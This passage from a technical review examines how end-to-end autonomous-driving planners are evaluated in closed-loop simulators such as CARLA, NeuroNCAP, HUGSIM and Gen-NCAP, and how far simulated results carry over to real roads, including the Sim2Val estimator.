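That limit would also hold only for roads as hazardous as the test routes. On an ordinary road, the crash rate per kilometre is the sum, over all types of situation, of how often each type occurs times how often the planner crashes in it. A benchmark measures the second factor and sets the first by design. Take two planners with these invented crash rates:

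| Situation | How often it occurs | Planner A crashes | Planner B crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unusual object blocks the lane | Once in 1,000 km | 20% | 5% |
| The car ahead brakes hard | Once in 10 km | 1% | 2% |

On a benchmark with equal numbers of both situations, A has a crash rate of 10.5% and B has one of 3.5%. On the road, A would crash 1.2 times per 1,000 kilometres and B would crash 2.05 times. B is therefore more robust in the unusual situation but more dangerous overall.

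CARLA's Leaderboard reports infractions per kilometre, but this figure can't be used as a crash rate for ordinary roads. The Leaderboard's public routes average 9 to 12 kilometres and contain around 100 staged situations each, or roughly one every 100 metres, which is more than any ordinary road has.

A credible report of robustness should therefore state:

- how many different routes and types of situation the test contains, and how many runs and separately trained copies of each planner it covers
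- an interval for every difference it claims, calculated from paired results, with the score on each route available to readers
- the version of the scoring rules, including time limits, the treatment of slow driving and what happens when the simulator crashes
- scores on matched familiar routes, and whether anyone adjusted the planner using the test routes
- the number of collisions of each kind and the distance driven
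- how the researchers chose the situations and what weight each one has in the average

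## Do results in simulation hold on real roads?

Suppose a simulated car is travelling at 15 metres per second when its planner detects a broken-down van 25.5 metres ahead. It brakes at 5 metres per second squared and stops 3 metres short. If a real car's brakes respond 0.3 seconds later than the simulated ones, the car covers 4.5 metres before it starts to slow down, and it hits the van at about 14 km/h.

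A simulator has to get four things right: vehicle dynamics, camera images, other drivers' behaviour, and how often each situation occurs. Images matter because a planner may detect a van later in a real camera image than in a rendered one. Other drivers' behaviour matters because a simulated driver following the car may leave more room than a real one would. The frequency of each situation matters because a benchmark's crash rate applies only to its own mix of situations.

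CARLA's streets are artificial and nuPlan doesn't render camera images, so neither shows how a camera-based planner would handle a real street. A newer type of simulator reconstructs a real street, including how it looks, from a recorded drive.

### Turning a recording into a simulator

*NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2024) builds a closed-loop test from nuScenes recordings. Its renderer uses a neural radiance field (NeRF), a network that learns a three-dimensional model of a scene from recorded images and can draw it from new positions. At each step, the renderer draws what the cameras would see, and a controller and vehicle model carry out the planner's path, as in nuPlan. The renderer can also remove other vehicles or give them new paths, so a car that drove past in the next lane can be shown stopped in front of the ego vehicle.

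The images are most reliable close to the recorded path. When the viewpoint moves sideways, as in a lane change, road markings may bend or smear. *HUGSIM* (2024) describes a simulator that uses Gaussian splatting, the technique behind pseudo-simulation's rendered views. It reduces the distortion by forcing the ground to be nearly flat within each small patch. Recordings also show most cars from only a few angles, so the simulator inserts cars from a separate set of more than 100, reconstructed from images taken from all sides.

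In a comparison on four recordings, HUGSIM's images from shifted viewpoints resembled real ones more closely than those from NeuRAD, the renderer in NeuroNCAP. HUGSIM also rendered 89 images per second, compared with NeuRAD's 2.6. It still has difficulty rendering very close objects and viewpoints far from the recorded path, and it may blur pedestrians because it treats all moving objects as rigid.

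### Staged collisions in NeuroNCAP

NeuroNCAP's three kinds of near-collision (stationary, head-on and from the side) are based on Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars. If both vehicles hold their speed and steering, they collide after about 4 seconds. Ljungbergh and colleagues designed the scenarios by hand from 14 nuScenes sequences and ran each one 100 times with small random changes to the other vehicle's position, angle and speed.

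The score goes from 0 to 5, and a car that can't avoid the collision gets partial credit for slowing down:

$$\text{score}=\begin{cases}5 & \text{if there is no collision}\\[2pt] 4\cdot\max\left(0,\;1-\dfrac{v_i}{v_r}\right) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *v<sub>i</sub>* is the impact speed and *v<sub>r</sub>* is what the impact speed would have been if the ego vehicle had done nothing. Halving the impact speed therefore earns 2 points.

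The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision. "Correction" is UniAD's final step, which moves the planned path away from other road users. VAD normally has no such step, so the researchers added one. The braking rule uses a model's detections but not its plan. It keeps the car's speed constant, but brakes if anything is within 2 metres of the car's line and less than 2 seconds ahead.

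| Planner | Stationary | Head-on | From the side | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD without correction | 87.8 | 98.4 | 79.6 | 0.73 |
| UniAD with correction | 34.8 | 92.4 | 78.8 | 1.84 |
| VAD without correction | 96.2 | 99.6 | 81.6 | 0.66 |
| VAD with correction | 28.7 | 73.6 | 49.8 | 2.75 |
| Braking rule, UniAD's detections | 9.6 | 100 | 100 | 2.65 |
| Braking rule, VAD's detections | 6.0 | 100 | 100 | 2.67 |

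On the original recordings of the same 14 sequences, the open-loop collision rate over three seconds was 0.21% for UniAD and 0.11% for VAD. In the staged scenarios, both networks drove into a stationary vehicle in most runs unless the correction step intervened, although they had usually detected the vehicle. In most cases, they detected the dangerous vehicle more than 80% of the time when it was 5 to 25 metres away, and the braking rule, using the same detections, avoided over 90% of the stationary vehicles.

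The correction step sometimes made the outcome worse. Because it moves each waypoint separately, it could push the later waypoints to the far side of the other vehicle, and the car then steered into that vehicle and accelerated. It also doesn't account enough for the ego vehicle's size, which led to glancing collisions.

The staged scenarios differ from the recordings in that the planner is driving and faces a danger that ordinary recordings don't contain. We can't tell from NeuroNCAP's results how much each difference contributes.

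*VaViM and VaVAM* (2025) reports that a later model, VaVAM, scored 2.38 in the head-on scenarios, compared with 1.44 for VAD with correction. But the simple braking rule scores about 1.8 there without avoiding any collisions, so part of the improvement may come from slower impacts. Ljungbergh and colleagues describe passing their test as necessary but not sufficient for good driving.

### Four levels of difficulty in HUGSIM

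NeuroNCAP doesn't penalise a car for never moving, but HUGSIM does, because its score includes the share of the route that the car completes (*R<sub>c</sub>*):

$$\text{HD-Score}=R_c\cdot\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{NC}_t\cdot\text{DAC}_t\cdot\frac{w_1\,\text{TTC}_t+w_2\,\text{C}_t}{w_1+w_2}$$

The other terms are NAVSIM's checks for collisions, leaving the road, time to collision and comfort, averaged over the *T* steps of the drive. The weights are *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub>. Unlike NAVSIM, HUGSIM also counts near-collisions and collisions with walls, fences and plants.

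The benchmark has more than 400 scenarios in over 70 scenes from four datasets: nuScenes, PandaSet, KITTI-360 and Waymo's. Easy scenarios have little traffic or replay the recorded traffic. Medium ones add obstacles, such as a car that drives slowly or stops suddenly. At the hard and extreme levels, some drivers try to hit the ego vehicle. Such a driver generates feasible paths, predicts where the ego vehicle will go, and picks the path that comes closest to it without hitting anyone else.

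The table gives average scores, multiplied by 100.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 48.7 | 29.5 | 27.3 | 14.3 |
| VAD | 24.3 | 9.9 | 10.4 | 8.2 |
| Latent TransFuser | 52.8 | 24.6 | 19.8 | 8.1 |

The easy level is the most informative about ordinary driving because it includes no attacks on the car, so attacks can't explain failures there. UniAD completed only 70% of the route distance on average and VAD 54%, even in easy scenes from nuScenes, the dataset they trained on. The extreme level is harder to interpret because even a careful driver might be unable to escape some of the attacks.

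*HUGSIM* suggests that VAD did badly because it had overfitted to nuScenes. In the easy scenes, VAD scored 34.8 on nuScenes and 15.4 on Waymo's data, which fits that explanation. But the simulator supplied only three of VAD's six cameras in the Waymo scenes, which could also explain the lower score. PandaSet's scenes were also unfamiliar to VAD but had all six cameras. VAD scored higher there than on nuScenes at the easy level (44.2 against 34.8) but lower at the hard level (8.7 against 20.4), so the results don't settle whether overfitting was the cause.

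All three models scored below 10 in KITTI-360's easy scenes. *HUGSIM* attributes this to narrow streets, many parked cars and a different image style. The reconstruction could also contribute. The simulator detects a collision with the background by counting the blobs inside the car's outline, so misplaced blobs could register as collisions that didn't happen. Replaying the human drives through the simulator, as Gao and colleagues did in their test of turns, would show how often this happens.

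An open-loop test would probably not reveal some of the recurring failures. The models predicted a clear road ahead even when something blocked it, probably because the recordings they learned from contain no collisions. They also detected slower cars but reacted too late, turning sharply at close range.

*Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) still found a large gap between open-loop and closed-loop results in photorealistic simulators for newer planners that generate paths by diffusion and similar methods. It proposes adjusting the path before the controller receives it, without changing the network, so that the car can follow the path better. A planner's score in these simulators therefore depends partly on the controller, as it does in CARLA and nuPlan.

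### Generated dangers and industry simulators

Designing scenarios by hand limits how many a benchmark can have. *Gen-NCAP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead creates them from written descriptions. One model draws the described object, a second turns the drawing into a 3D shape, and GPT-4o sets its size and path. A video model cleans up each frame before the planner receives it. The benchmark has 300 scenarios of eight types, built on 47 nuScenes clips.

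Four end-to-end models crashed in 85.0% to 87.6% of the scenarios. The standard error on each rate is about 2 percentage points even if all 300 scenarios are independent, so these results are weak evidence about which model is safest. They are consistent with NeuroNCAP's finding that such models mostly fail in staged collisions.

Gen-NCAP's own score also accounts for how bad a collision is:

$$\text{GNS}=\frac{100}{1+k\,s\,v}$$

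The score is 100 if there is no collision. Otherwise it depends on the ego vehicle's speed *v*, the volume *s* of the object it hit, and a weight *k* for the type of object. A car has roughly 20 times the volume of a pedestrian, so the pedestrian weight has to be more than 20 times the car weight for hitting a person to count as worse. VAD has the highest score, 39.4. DiffusionDrive scores 27.5, although it has the lowest collision rate.

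Training on the generated scenes helped a little. After fine-tuning on them, VAD's collision rate in NeuroNCAP fell from 90% to 85%.

NVIDIA's *Scaling Neural Reconstruction for Closed-Loop Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* describes NuRec, a platform that converts driving logs into Gaussian-splat scenes for closed-loop tests. NVIDIA presents it as a safe way to test rare situations, but the logs only contain situations that a car has encountered, so developers still have to add any others.

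*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) trains a planner by reinforcement learning inside a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will develop in response to the car's actions. According to the paper, this reduced collisions and helped the planner complete more scenarios. The test scenes were new, but the same kind of world model produced both the training and the test scenarios. A planner could do well by learning the world model's mistakes, so a test in a different simulator would be stronger evidence.

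### When the image is at fault

If a planner fails in a reconstructed scene, the cause could be a blurred or missing object in the image. Researchers usually check for this by running the same model on real images and on rendered copies of them. Ljungbergh and colleagues did so on their 14 sequences:

| Model | Images | Error over 3 seconds (m) | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Real | 1.16 | 0.490 |
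| UniAD | Rendered | 1.24 | 0.489 |
| VAD | Real | 1.01 | 0.449 |
| VAD | Rendered | 1.16 | 0.413 |

On the detection score, which runs from 0 to 1, VAD fell from 0.449 to 0.413 and UniAD hardly changed. The small increases in displacement error can't show that rendered images are good enough, because that measure barely responds even to blank ones. Averaged over one, two and three seconds, VAD's error rose by 0.07 metres with rendered images. When Li, Yu and colleagues replaced all of VAD's images with blank ones in their 2023 study, its error rose by only 0.09 metres, though on different scenes.

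The same objection applies to *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), which treats similar open-loop errors on real and rendered images as confirmation that its simulator is faithful. In Gen-NCAP's check, VAD's error over one second was 0.43 metres on real images but 0.35 metres on Gen-NCAP's images. A perfect copy would leave the error unchanged, so the video model may be making the scenes easier to drive in.

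Detection tests are more sensitive to the difference between real and rendered images. *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* (Lindström, Hess and colleagues, 2024) tested three object detectors and a road-mapping model on real and rendered images from 111 nuScenes scenes. The rendered images came from NeuRAD, which NeuroNCAP also uses. On these images, the average precision of the detector FCOS3D fell by more than half, while that of BEVFormer fell the least. Most of the loss came from missed or spurious objects, and the detectors were fairly accurate about the positions and sizes of the objects they did find.

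NeuroNCAP may report smaller losses partly because its check was easier, since it excluded pedestrians and anything more than 30 metres away. The models also differ, so a renderer that is good enough for one planner may give misleading results for another. Each new planner therefore needs its own check.

Lindström and colleagues also measured how well a detector's output on a rendered image agreed with its output on the real one. Two sets of detections can have the same accuracy but contain different mistakes, which matters if a crash depends on whether the detector finds one particular car. Agreement fell with distance, so the detector may report a hazard to the planner earlier or later in simulation than it would on the road.

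Developers can reduce the gap by training a detector on some rendered images. This raised precision on rendered images by 74% for FCOS3D and by 46% for PETR, the third detector, with slight losses on real images. But the simulated result then applies to the retrained detector, so the real car would have to use that version.

These checks use viewpoints on or near the recorded path, where a real image exists for comparison, but a planner that drifts off that path needs images from elsewhere. Pseudo-simulation offers some indirect evidence about those images. Cao and colleagues found that displaced viewpoints hurt a model's planning much more than its map of the surroundings. Weather is a larger gap. Lindström and colleagues left out night scenes and heavy rain because no neural renderer for driving data could handle lens flare and spray, and NeuroNCAP doesn't cover rain either. Those simulators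 can't test some of the most common kinds of distribution shift.

### Real images and human ratings

Waymo's end-to-end driving dataset uses no rendering. Human raters score possible plans for a recorded situation, so more than one plan can earn a good score. Guan and colleagues list the dataset among the tests that cover rare situations and human preferences.

A safe stop behind a broken-down van can therefore score well even if the recorded driver changed lanes. The test is still open-loop, though, so raters can only judge how safe a plan looks. A plan that looks safe may fail if the car can't follow it or another driver reacts unexpectedly.

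### Comparing simulated drives with real ones

Planners trained in simulation can drive real cars. *Learning to Drive from Simulation without Real World Labels* (2018) reports that a system trained without human demonstrations from real roads drove on public urban roads in the United Kingdom. The system learned to translate between simulated and real images while it learned to drive. However, a demonstration with one system can't show whether a better score in simulation means better driving on real roads.

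To find out, researchers would have to run several planners both in simulation and on real roads, which is difficult. *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark built on digital copies of real junctions, explains that it includes no controlled road test because traffic at a real junction never repeats itself exactly, so two planners can't face the same situation, and staging the traffic would endanger other people. The planner would also have to run fast enough on the car's own computer, cope with different sensors and work with real steering and brakes. A closed test track with dummy vehicles would solve the problem of repeating the traffic. NeuroNCAP's stationary scenario would be a good place to start, because the obstacle doesn't need to move.

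Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, take a different approach and use simulation to make a limited number of real drives more informative. They run one system on real roads, then run simulations of the same situations and check how well the two sets of results agree. They also simulate many other recorded situations. Their estimate of real performance is:

$$\hat{\mu}=\bar{F}+\beta\,(\bar{G}'-\bar{G})$$

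*F̄* is the average result of the real drives, *Ḡ* is the average simulated result in the same situations, and *Ḡ*′ is the average simulated result in the additional situations. The constant *β* depends on how closely the simulated results track the real ones.

Suppose a car makes an emergency stop on 10 of 100 real drives. The simulator reproduces all 10 stops but adds 10 false ones, so its emergency-stop rate is 20%. In 10,000 further simulated situations, the rate is 24%. *β* is about 0.5, so the estimated real rate is 10% + 0.5 × (24% − 20%) = 12%. The simulator's rate is twice the real one, but this doesn't bias the estimate because the formula uses only the difference between the two simulated rates.

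The gain in precision depends on *ρ*, the correlation between real and simulated results:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{\mu})=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(F)}{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right)$$

Here *n* is the number of real drives and *k* is the number of additional simulations. In the example, *ρ* is about 0.67, so the 100 real drives are equivalent to about 179. Unlimited simulation would raise this only to 180. Beyond a certain point, a developer gains more from improving the simulator than from running more simulations.

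Luo and colleagues tested the method on simulated and real driving, on open-loop and closed-loop scores in nuPlan, and on a four-legged robot. In all three cases, the estimates were less uncertain than those from the target data alone. This is direct evidence that simulated results can carry information about real driving, but the evidence concerns how one system's results vary between situations. A simulator could predict well which junctions are hard for a planner and still rank two planners in the wrong order.

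The method also requires the additional situations to be a fair sample of those the car will meet. NeuroNCAP's collisions and HUGSIM's attackers are deliberately unrepresentative, so adding them would distort the estimate. The method also provides little information about very rare events. If a type of crash happens once in a million kilometres, 100 real drives will almost certainly include none, so there will be no real result to compare with the simulation. Luo and colleagues say developers need to test for rare and known failures separately.

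Some rare events also affect many cars at once. If a power cut switched off every traffic light in a district, one driverless car that stopped and waited at a dark junction might be acting safely, but fifty doing the same could block the streets, including for ambulances. NeuroNCAP, HUGSIM and Gen-NCAP each score one ego vehicle at a time, so passing all their scenarios would not show how a fleet running the same planner would behave in a power cut.
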